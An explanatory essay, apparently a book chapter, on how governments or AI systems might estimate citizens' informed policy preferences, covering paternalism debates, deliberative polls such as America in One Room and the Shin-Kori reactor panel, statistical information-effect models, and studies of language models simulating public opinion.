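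Robert Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. He writes for citizens who employ officials as their agents, not for a benevolent planner. Those citizens may know that a shop display affects what they buy and still want officials to respect their choices. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, says the larger project is to replace economists' utilitarianism with contractarianism, which asks what individuals could agree to instead of what produces the most welfare. Thoma (2020) finds Sugden's critique of purification powerful.

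Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that even if people have true preferences, a planner can't learn enough to act on them. She would have to know how large each person's bias is, how it interacts with their other biases and what they already do about it. For example, a man with a weakness for cola may keep none in the house, so a tax based on his cravings would target a problem he has already solved.

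### Which objections apply to a factual error

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are simply mistakes. For example, energy companies may sell identical electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can conclude that these customers would rather pay less without imagining an inner agent. The case is easy because the prices rank the tariffs in the same order however a customer perceives them, whereas there is no such ranking for Joe's choice about whether to take the cake.

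The top tenth's share of income, like the price of electricity, has a right answer, even if economists argue over how to measure it. The inner-agent objection therefore doesn't protect the resident's belief that the figure is 30%, though it may protect her target of 25%. Eriksson and Simpson's respondents gave very different ideals in percentages and in dollars, much like the two prices of the mug, and no income statistic can show which ideal people really want. Even after a system corrects every relevant belief, the aim it gets can still depend on how it asked the question.

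A designer can also mistake an unusual choice for a false belief. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. This combination violates standard decision theory, because the second choice is just the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options. Economists can model these choices by supposing that people exaggerate the difference between a 99% chance and certainty. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose that a doctor treating an unconscious patient could use such a model to "correct" the patient's earlier survey answers.

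But people who make these choices have just read the true probabilities and could repeat them. Infante and colleagues point out that these people behave *as if* they held false beliefs that they almost certainly don't hold. An AI system that inferred voters' beliefs from their choices could make the same error. If someone voted as if she believed that the top tenth receive 15%, the system might try to correct that belief when she already knew the true figure and simply disliked taxes. The system should check whether a voter holds a false belief before trying to correct it.

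Rizzo and Whitman's objection applies almost fully to factual errors, because a ministry that knows the resident is wrong still has to guess whether she would keep her target if she knew the facts. It can avoid guessing only by informing her and asking again.

Sugden's position is harder to apply. Someone who buys petrol in a bottle labelled "gin" didn't get the opportunity he thought he had, so anyone who values opportunity has a reason to want accurate labels. That supports informing the resident. But offering people more options can't settle which tax to adopt, because everyone in the country has to live under the same one.

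### Whose ideals planners impose

All these theories assume that planners try to discover what other people want. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) tested what people do when they can restrict someone else's options.

In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 "choice architects" decided which of three payments a later participant could choose from. In one version, the options were €15 in six months, €2 now plus €9 in six months, or €4 now plus €2 in six months. The architects could advise against an option, write a message or remove the option. Their decisions didn't affect their own pay. Removing an option also couldn't spare the participant any temptation, because the participant ranked all three without knowing which were available.

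Across the main versions, architects removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient option 5% of the time. About 38% of architects never removed any option. In 65% of the cases where they did, they said the smaller set was better for the other person. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Architects were stricter with people who said they were impatient and regretted it than with people who were happily impatient, so they weren't simply ignoring the other person's wishes.

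The options in this experiment were sums of money with dates attached, so nobody needed protection from a factual error. The architects were mostly overriding a preference for having money now. They restricted choices at least as often when Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, even though the delay removed the immediate rewards that behavioural economists often justify such restrictions by calling too tempting.

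The architects also projected their own ideals onto others. Those who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience. They wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they did, so strict architects didn't expect to restrict more people's choices than lenient architects expected to. Similarly, when Ambuehl and colleagues asked about real policies, lighter drinkers were more willing to raise alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country, where they wouldn't have to pay them.

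The stakes were small, and the architects weren't policy experts, who might do better. Still, people treated a different taste as a mistake even when they meant well and could give advice. The designers of an AI system could do something similar when they choose which of the public's beliefs to correct. A designer who favours redistribution may think it more urgent to correct ignorance about top incomes than ignorance about the economic costs of taxation, and sincerely expect informed voters to agree with her.

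### Shopping and voting

A shopper who overvalues a drink mostly harms herself, while a mistaken voter mostly affects other people. Suppose a bad tax policy would cost each of 10 million residents $1,000, and one resident has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. If she mistakenly votes for it, her vote costs her a tenth of a cent on average and costs everyone else about $10,000 combined. She has almost no financial reason to spend an evening checking the figures, unlike a shopper about to waste $1,000 of her own money.

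An official who sets aside a mistaken vote to protect other people isn't acting paternalistically, though the act may be wrong for other reasons. Mill held that even the sale of goods falls under society's jurisdiction because it affects other people's interests, and a vote on taxes affects them too. *Rejecting Nonpaternalist Motivation* also distinguishes imposing a view of fairness on a group from classic paternalism, which means keeping people from harm against their will.

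But appealing to harm doesn't settle which policy is right. The resident's mistake would save the top tenth a lot of money. Whether her vote harms others overall depends on how much the top tenth ought to pay, which is what the vote was supposed to decide.

In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers statistical estimates of what people would want if they knew more. He asks whether governments could use them for consumers as well as voters, but is wary of doing so. A country has to adopt one policy for everybody, so it is enough to know how information would change the overall distribution of opinion. Purchases, however, are made individually. If better-informed people bought more index funds, as he suspects they would, it wouldn't follow that any particular investor should, because her circumstances or tastes may differ from the average.

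Consumers' knowledge is also more likely to result from their tastes than to cause them. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but probably because they already liked reptiles. By contrast, few people study international trade because they find it fun. Caplan thinks this difference makes the estimates more trustworthy for voters than for consumers. He also says openly that the estimates tend to make the public look more libertarian, as he is himself. After the Cologne experiment, that is a reason to let people with other politics check the estimates, though it doesn't make them wrong.

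Caplan's contrast shows why a group average is more useful for setting a tax than for choosing someone's investments, but it doesn't show that officials may substitute the average for people's votes. A shopper who can't buy a drink loses only the drink, and perhaps gains some health, while a voter whose preference officials replace loses her say in a decision that belongs to her as much as to anyone else, even if the new policy makes her better off. Suppose an election office learned that 10,000 people had voted for a candidate because they wrongly believed she opposed a tax, and moved their votes to her rival. Most people would call that election fraud, even if the office was right about every one of those voters.

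## What do citizens conclude after briefing and discussion?

Officials who may not alter people's votes can still give some voters the facts and ask them again. The best-known method is the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the same survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s. His laboratory at Stanford University has since run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026).

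A correction experiment usually gives people one or two facts and takes a few minutes. A deliberative poll takes days and tries to cover everything that bears on the choice, so it should come closer to people's informed preferences. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone has seen the briefing.
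2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing for accuracy and balance.
3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, and splits at random into small groups. Moderators keep the discussion civil and keep their own views out of it.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts with opposing views.
5. Everyone fills in the original survey again, in private.
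6. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions.

Participants don't vote as a group or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to conform. The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without deliberation. If support for a tax rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 among controls, the organisers can attribute only 8 points to deliberation.

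### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. All but three stayed to the end. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home.

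Fishkin and colleagues focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. Republicans moved furthest on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%, and support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. Opinions in the control group hardly changed.

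Seven of the 26 proposals concerned the economy and taxes. The table gives each party's average rating before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government-funded savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| $15 federal minimum wage | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Free public university for those who can't afford it | 7.6 → 6.5 | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Annual wealth tax on the richest | 8.2 → 7.3 | 3.8 → 3.9 |
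| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.5 → 1.6 | 5.8 → 3.5 |

Democrats became less supportive of expensive programmes. Their support fell from 62% to 21% for the savings bond and from 82% to 59% for the $15 minimum wage. They worried about the national debt and about setting one wage for regions with very different costs. Views on taxing the rich moved much less, and Republicans largely dropped their support for the corporate tax cut. Participants moved to the right on economic questions on average, but they didn't simply turn against redistribution.

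In the correction experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, facts about inequality raised support for a higher minimum wage by three points. The Dallas participants also heard the case against raising it, and their support for a specific increase fell. The two questions differ, but this is another sign that an "informed" answer depends on which facts people receive. The estate tax result is easier to explain, because the survey question stated that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, so everyone had learned who pays it before the weekend began.

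Typical shifts are smaller. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 divisive proposals, but significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed questions from four American deliberative polls, including nine questions on taxes and benefits, and found that the gap between the parties shrank by an average of 0.31 points on the ten-point scale.

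Participants in Dallas also rated each proposal separately, so they could approve a set of policies that the government couldn't afford. A system that designs taxes needs a set of answers that fits the budget. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* reports surveys from August 2026 that asked nearly 20,000 people in politically competitive states and districts how to close the shortfall in Social Security, the US state pension. Majorities of both parties favoured taxing income above $400,000 for the programme, reducing benefits for the highest earners, and gradually raising both the payroll tax and the retirement age. Together these changes would eliminate the shortfall. Majorities also favoured some benefit increases that would slightly enlarge the shortfall. Because these were surveys and not deliberative polls, they don't show whether people would still agree after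 a weekend of discussion.

### What lasted

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later. They combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single liberal-to-conservative score. The participants' scores had moved considerably back towards where they started, and a comparison with the control group showed no clear remaining effect on their policy views.

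The two groups did differ in their voting intentions. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, and the control group by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and felt that their opinions were worth hearing. They found no sign that uneven dropout had caused the difference, but their analysis explains little of it. The 24-point gap between the margins is equivalent to about 12 in every 100 people switching from Trump to Biden, while the weekend's shift in policy views accounts for an increase of only about two points in the probability of voting for Biden.

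Fishkin and colleagues reply that fading doesn't undermine the poll as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. This reply is good if participants forgot what they had learned, but weaker if they decided at home that the group had swayed them. As with the correction experiments, a later survey can't show which happened. A government that adopted the September answers would have to defend its policy to people who had since gone back to their old views.

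Opinions don't always revert after deliberation. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* describes a six-day panel on energy and climate that changed participants' opinions in two of five policy areas, and the changes were still present six months later. The Dallas participants, by contrast, had returned home during a bitter presidential campaign.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

South Korea's government acted on a deliberative poll in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power, but two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were already 28.8% complete. Work stopped while a committee consulted the public.

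According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the committee surveyed 20,000 people, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part. It chose 500, matching them to the larger sample by sex, age and opinion about the reactors, and 471 finished. Over about a month they received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures. They then spent three days listening to both sides, talking in groups of nine or ten, and questioning experts.

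In the end, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his original pledge to do the same. Construction resumed, but he ruled out any further reactors.

The head of the commission said that participants had become increasingly convinced that construction should resume, and that many in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). However, support among people who had taken a side barely changed. It was 57.0% before the briefing, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three-day meeting, according to Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study of whether AI agents can imitate such a panel.

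Both accounts can be true, because many participants started out undecided. In a group of 100 people, for example, 40 might want to finish the reactors, 30 might want to stop and 30 might not know. If the undecided then split 18 to 12, support rises from 40 to 58 without anyone switching sides, but support among those with an opinion rises only from 57% to 58%. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, finds that most of the initially undecided ended up favouring construction. The Korean poll therefore seems to have done more to help people form opinions than to correct existing ones.

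Ordinary polls differed from each other by more than deliberation changed this share. Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* reports that in July Gallup Korea found 37% for construction and 41% against, or 47% support among those with a view. The panel began at 57%. This gap is hard to attribute to nuclear supporters being more willing to attend, because the committee had matched the panel to its larger survey on this question. Differences in wording or timing are more likely explanations. A control group would have helped isolate the effect of deliberation, particularly because the public was also watching televised debates about the reactors.

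Deliberation can change opinion much more on other questions. In a later Korean poll on electoral reform, support for filling more seats by proportional representation rose from 27% to 70%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform*.

### New facts or other people?

A deliberative poll combines facts, arguments, experts and discussion with strangers. The second survey measures people's informed preferences if they changed their minds because they learned something, but not if they changed them because they came to like the other participants.

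Fishkin and colleagues think information alone isn't enough. They cite studies by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2020) in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They add that in a partisan climate, bare facts may backfire and harden people's views. The evidence for this backfire effect is weak. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) cites a study by Wood and Porter that found essentially no backfire across 52 issues and 10,100 people.

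Other evidence suggests that information can be enough to change opinions without discussion. The Japanese government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012 and surveyed 285 participants before the briefing, after it, and after the discussions. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that support for abandoning nuclear power started at 32.6% and rose after people read the materials but before the forum began. In the Shin-Kori poll, the small change among people with an opinion also came before the three-day meeting. In the American correction experiment, four plain sentences on the estate tax moved support by 11 points.

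These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Japanese and Korean participants knew they would soon discuss the material with strangers, so they probably read it more carefully than people who receive a leaflet and expect no discussion. Surveying the same people after each stage can't show how they would have responded to the briefing if no meeting had been planned. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to receive only the briefing, without telling them to expect a discussion.

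Discussion changes feelings as well as policy views. In Dallas, Democrats' ratings of Republicans on a 100-point warmth scale rose by 13 points, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's stayed flat. Robert Luskin and colleagues studied a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland after which Protestants and Catholics each considered the other community more trustworthy. Greater warmth doesn't itself teach people facts about immigration or taxes, but the discussions that create it can. Many people in Dallas, for example, had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and could describe how the law affected them.

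If new facts drive the changes, people who learn more should change more. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) tested this on the Korean poll and found that the role of learning depended on which way a person's opinion moved. Learning also deepened political divides. Even a simple correlation between learning and opinion change would have been hard to interpret, because nobody assigned participants to learn a lot or a little, and those who studied hardest may have been the most willing to reconsider.

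Accurate information should separate people who agreed only by accident, so the deeper divides aren't necessarily a failure, even though the parties in Dallas moved closer together. For example, the two residents who asked for a 25% tax for different reasons would no longer agree once they learned the top tenth's true share. A designer therefore shouldn't judge a briefing by whether it brings people together.

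### Who attends, and who writes the briefing

Only about 30% of the Koreans surveyed were willing to take part. Before the event, proponents of the method argued in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that the organisers should compare attendees with the full sample, and that a successful poll will show few significant differences in demographics or attitudes. Fishkin and colleagues made similar checks in Dallas. Participants and controls didn't differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and before the weekend they had almost identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them.

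Those checks are useful, but they compare people before they deliberate. Two people can start with the same opinion and respond differently to the same evidence. If people who give up a weekend to discuss politics are unusually open to persuasion, the poll will overstate how far the rest of the public would move.

The samples are also small. In October 2025 Fishkin's laboratory held a deliberative poll on rules for AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, whose AI law was under discussion. With a random sample of 202, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 7 points, and with 52 it is about 14. In July 2026 the laboratory helped bring 400 first-time voters to Washington for a similar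 event (Hoover Institution, 2026). The margin for a sample of that size is about 5 points, which is good enough to tell whether most people favour a tax, but not to set separate rates for a dozen kinds of household.

Whoever writes the briefing chooses which facts citizens see. In Korea, each side wrote its own chapter of the sourcebook, and the committee reversed the order of these chapters in half the copies. Experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments, so a chapter could contain only accurate figures and still mislead by leaving some out. Giving two sides equal space also suggests that their cases are equally strong. If nearly all the evidence favors one side, a balanced briefing can leave people with a new misperception.

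Organisers also choose the question. The Korean government asked whether to finish two reactors after it had already suspended work on them. Critics said this put pressure on the panel to vote against the reactors, but the panel voted to finish them.

### Is a weekend long enough?

The political scientist Scott Althaus objects that a weekend doesn't make someone well informed. The Dallas timetable partly supports him. It alternated 90-minute group discussions and 90-minute expert sessions, and each of the five policy areas had both. If each area had one of each, participants had about 19 minutes per proposal. The Korean participants had a month for one decision, and many still complained of too little time to talk. Their group sessions lasted an hour, and they spent much of that time agreeing on a question for the experts.

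One reply draws on Fishkin's account of the method, in which a deliberative poll is supposed to show what people would think under good conditions for considering an issue. Those conditions only have to be better than the ones in which people answer ordinary polls. In the terms used earlier, the poll aims at an informed preference rather than a full-information preference, so participants don't need to grasp every relevant fact.

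An informed choice requires participants to lose the false beliefs it depends on. Attending a deliberative poll doesn't guarantee that, just as reading the facts about the estate tax often didn't. A ministry that held such a poll on the flat tax should therefore finish by asking participants what share of income the top tenth receive. If the resident still says 30%, her second answer about the tax is no better informed than her first on the point that matters most.

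### Do people change their aims or only the means?

Most deliberative polls report opinions on policies, which don't show whether people's aims have changed. When Democrats in Dallas turned against the savings bond, they may still have wanted to help poor children but concluded that the bond was a poor way to do it, or they may have started to care more about the national debt.

Researchers could test this by asking about facts and values separately. They could start with the Dallas questionnaire, in which Wali and Tayyab count nine factual questions and seven about abstract principles alongside the 47 policy proposals. If a participant's factual answers and policy ratings changed while her principles stayed the same, she probably changed her mind about the means.

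The Korean poll asked about the long-term goal as well as the immediate decision. While 59.5% voted to finish the two reactors, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the current level and 9.7% wanted more, according to Power Magazine. Isozaki infers that participants wanted less nuclear power but judged that the country couldn't switch to other sources immediately. Matsui (2020) reports in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* that support grew during the process both for finishing the reactors and for phasing out nuclear power.

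Isozaki's explanation may apply to fewer people than it seems to. The two majorities add up to 112.7%, so at least 12.7% of the panel, about 60 people, belonged to both. The overlap was no larger than that if everyone who voted to stop construction also wanted less nuclear power. Even then, those 60 people would have decided the result, because if they had voted according to their long-term goal alone, 53.2% of the panel would have chosen to abandon the reactors.

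Moon's decision to finish the two reactors and build no more fits both answers. Isozaki notes that Japanese media looked only at the vote on construction, missed the second answer, and reported that South Koreans had rejected the phase-out.

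## Can informed preferences be estimated without informing the public?

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and each one covers only the questions on its agenda. A cheaper approach uses the answers of people who already know a lot about politics to estimate what everyone else would say if they knew as much. Political scientists call the gap between the public's reported opinions and its estimated informed opinions an *information effect*.

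The best-informed respondents tend to be richer and better educated than the public as a whole, so counting only their answers wouldn't show what an informed public would prefer. In the 1990s, Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus developed a statistical method to estimate what people would prefer if their knowledge changed but their circumstances stayed the same. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) sets out the steps and proposes using the method to decide elections.

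### How the method works

Researchers survey people about a policy and record characteristics such as their age, income, education, religion and party. They also quiz everyone on facts such as who the Speaker of the House is or which party controls Congress. They then fit a model that predicts each person's opinion from their quiz score and characteristics. Finally, they set everyone's quiz score to the maximum in the model, leave the other characteristics unchanged, and average the new predictions.

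The model is usually a logistic regression, which turns a score *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *p* is the probability that a respondent supports the policy, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the policy is a tax above 40%, and the only characteristic in the model is whether a person owns her home. The fitted score might be

*z* = −1 + 1.5*K* + 0.8*H* − 2*KH*

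where *K* is the share of the quiz she got right, and *H* is 1 for a homeowner and 0 for a renter. The last term allows knowledge to affect owners and renters differently. The numbers are invented, and real models include a dozen or so characteristics.

A renter who got 40% of the quiz right has a score of −1 + 1.5 × 0.4, or −0.4, which gives a 40% probability that she supports the tax. If she had got everything right, her score would be 0.5 and the probability 62%. The model estimates that 62% of fully informed renters support the tax and assigns her that probability, which doesn't show what she in particular would think.

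A homeowner with the same quiz result also starts at 40% but drops to 33% with full knowledge. In a country split evenly between such renters and owners, overall support would rise by only about 8 points, from 40% to 48%, although individuals would move by an average of about 15 points in one direction or the other.

### How far opinion moves

Actual surveys show a similar pattern. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus found that full information changed overall support in American surveys by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and individuals' probability of support by an average of 12.8 points. The informed public was less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. A redistributive tax involves both equality and the limits of government, so these results don't show which way informed opinion on it would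 move.

Individual shifts were larger among poor people, rural residents and people who had not finished high school. The method therefore revises the recorded views of the poor more than those of the rich, which matters for redistribution because the poor stand to gain from it. Althaus's 2003 book chapter *The Impact of Information Effects* connects this problem to Marx's claim that workers suffer from a "false consciousness" about their own interests. Marx thought an observer could identify those interests whatever the workers said they wanted. The statistical method relies on what better-informed people in similar circumstances say, so it gives the poor somewhat more authority over the answer than Marx's approach does.

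Effects on elections are smaller. Bartels's *How smart is the American voter?* describes a 1996 study that compared people's votes in presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes they would have cast if fully informed. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better, but all six winners would still have won. Information can matter more when there are more parties. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which informing voters probably changed the result of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

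Ahlstrom-Vij also modelled the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using 1,467 complete responses to a 2017 survey. Support for Remain was 49.4% among these respondents and 54.5% once the model gave them all the top knowledge score. When the model also allowed people to abstain, support was 55%.

In Ahlstrom-Vij's proposed "modelled democracy", everyone would take part in an election by answering interview questions and a knowledge quiz, and the modelled votes would determine the winner. This raises the question of whether citizens would have to accept the result, and it also gives parties a reason to interfere with the quiz. If the Leave campaign had taught its supporters the answers, the model would have found a weaker link between knowledge and support for Remain, even if nobody had learned anything about Europe. Researchers who use the method only to study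 opinion don't have this problem, because campaigns gain nothing by coaching survey respondents.

### Does knowledge cause the difference?

The method assumes that people who learned more would come to resemble similar people who already know more. In a correction experiment, researchers randomly assign who receives accurate information, but here they compare people whose knowledge already differs. Two people of the same age, income and education may differ in curiosity, friends or trust in the news, and any of these could affect both quiz scores and politics. Opinions can also affect knowledge. Some Remain voters may have followed politics more closely after the referendum because they had lost.

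The referendum estimate depends heavily on which characteristics the model holds constant.

| Characteristics held constant | Estimated informed support for Remain | Change from 49.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

The survey measured authoritarian attitudes by asking about the death penalty, prison sentences and young people's respect for traditional values. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers not to control for these attitudes, because becoming informed early in life may prevent an authoritarian disposition from developing. If so, holding them constant hides part of knowledge's effect. But the disposition might come first, making people less interested in politics and more likely to vote Leave. In that case, failing to control for it attributes to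 knowledge a difference it didn't cause. The survey data are consistent with both explanations.

A ministry modelling tax preferences would face the same problem with the belief that hard work pays off. It would have to choose between holding that belief constant, which treats it as part of who a person is, and letting it vary, which treats it as something that information may change. The choice depends on the philosophical question of how much of a person's outlook a designer may correct, and here it changes the estimate by a factor of two.

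The 5.1-point shift is also uncertain because of chance. Ahlstrom-Vij's reported statistical test for the main model implies a margin of error of about three points, so even if the model includes the right characteristics, the shift could plausibly be anywhere from two to eight points.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies to worries about hidden bias that no electoral system could meet a demand for certainty, since low turnout or badly drawn districts can also distort the public's will. That is a good answer to anyone who rejects the method because a bias might exist, but it is less convincing here, where adding one plausible variable halves the result.

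The method also has to extrapolate. If only three of the surveyed renters who left school early got every quiz question right, the estimate of what that group would prefer if fully informed depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating knowledge to preferences. Data on well-informed people are likely to be scarcest in the groups whose knowledge the model raises the most.

Informed people may also differ from others because they know their party's position. The political scientist John Zaller found that people who know more about politics are better at accepting messages that fit their ideology and rejecting the rest. A model that simulates a higher quiz score for a Democrat may therefore be estimating what she would say after hearing more from leading Democrats. Ahlstrom-Vij considers this a reasonable division of labour, in which voters rely on better-informed people who share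 their values. But relying on politicians corrects a voter's misperceptions only if the ones she follows have the facts right.

### General knowledge and the facts that matter

Another problem for tax policy is that the quiz doesn't ask about inequality. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the choice of questions hardly matters, since people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Scores on even short quizzes correlate fairly well with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. This is good evidence that the quiz measures general political knowledge, but someone who can name every cabinet minister can still be wrong about inequality, for example by thinking that the top tenth receive 30% of income.

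In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens used surveys and randomised experiments to test how specific facts affect policy views. Facts such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid changed people's views in ways that general knowledge scores did not capture. The effect was greatest among people who already knew the most about politics.

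People whom the Bartels and Althaus method treats as fully informed can still hold false beliefs that affect their preferences. If everyone believed that the top tenth receive 30%, raising quiz scores to the maximum would leave that error in place and change opinions for reasons unrelated to it. To estimate the effect of correcting a particular belief, a ministry would do better to measure that belief directly or run a correction experiment.

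### Asking a language model about public opinion

Language models could make estimates even cheaper by removing the need for a new survey. In *persona simulation*, researchers ask a model to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a 58-year-old woman in Busan with a high-school education, and repeat this for thousands of profiles.

Philosophers who study this use of AI distinguish between using predicted preferences as evidence and using them as part of the decision procedure. Officials who use a prediction as evidence might identify likely objections to a tax, then check them with real people. A prediction used in the procedure helps decide the outcome, as a vote would. A system can predict which policies people prefer or the values behind those preferences. To correct the resident's 25% tax, it has to infer her aim for the top tenth, which is harder than predicting what tax she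 would ask for.

Current models are often inaccurate even at the easier task of reproducing opinions people already hold. Jang and colleagues created 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and used them to test six models on eight policy questions from two national surveys between August and October 2026. The level of support each model produced differed from the survey result by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

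These errors are very large, since guessing 50% on every question would have been off by only 9 points on average. On one question, 56% of people in the human survey favoured government support for families through tax benefits rather than cash payments, but at most 11% of the personas in each model did.

Giving the main model each persona's sex, age, education and region reduced its average error from 41 points to 30, but adding a full life story didn't reduce it further (31 points). Its personas were also too similar to one another. When they answered the original questionnaire, two from the same demographic group picked an identical pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The model did no better than chance at predicting which of two groups would be more supportive.

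Most of the models were recent, but at least four were lightweight versions, and Jang and colleagues switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but progress in other areas doesn't guarantee it. GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, was no closer to Korean opinion than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

Asking a model directly what share of a group would choose each answer may produce fewer errors than persona simulation. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups. The direct request came closer to the real distribution 77% of the time and avoided most of the false uniformity. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 whose training data may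 have included summaries of the survey. The study also concerns opinions people already hold, so it can't show how well the method would predict informed ones.

### Simulating a change of mind

To predict informed preferences, a model must also estimate how people's opinions change when they learn something. Jang and colleagues put personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. The debates looked convincing. Agents replied to one another, gave reasons for both sides and often changed their positions.

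The researchers then ran the same agents without letting them see what the others said. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the debates, so most of the movement didn't depend on hearing other agents. Far fewer agents switched sides when a single line in the prompt reminded them which side they had started on.

Jang and colleagues also built 498 agents from the survey records of real South Koreans, matched to the panel that considered the Shin-Kori reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors had stayed between 57% and 59%, but the agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across six models. After the agents read short summaries of the cases for and against, support fell in five of the six models. After the debates, a majority of agents in every model favored abandoning the reactors.

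All six models gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked for it directly, so ignorance of the result doesn't explain the failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents read only two short paragraphs and had no experts to question, but that can't account for their wrong starting opinions. A prediction that the panel wouldn't change would have been off by about two points.

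Wali and Tayyab ran a similar test using profiles of the participants in America in One Room. They compared answers before and after the briefing, including answers to five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly. The real participants became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on the ten-point scale.

| Respondents | Change in hostility to the other party |
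|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, three models moved five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 barely moved. The human change was small, so a factor of seven amounts to 1.2 points, but a forecast of no change would still have been closer than any of the models. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, with the newest dating from late 2025 and the others from around the start of that year.

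In another version, the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in real people after a weekend of political discussion. A simulation therefore needs a control condition, just as an experiment on people does. In Gemini, hostility fell by 1.36 points after the political briefing, which is only about 0.6 points more than after the encyclopedia articles.

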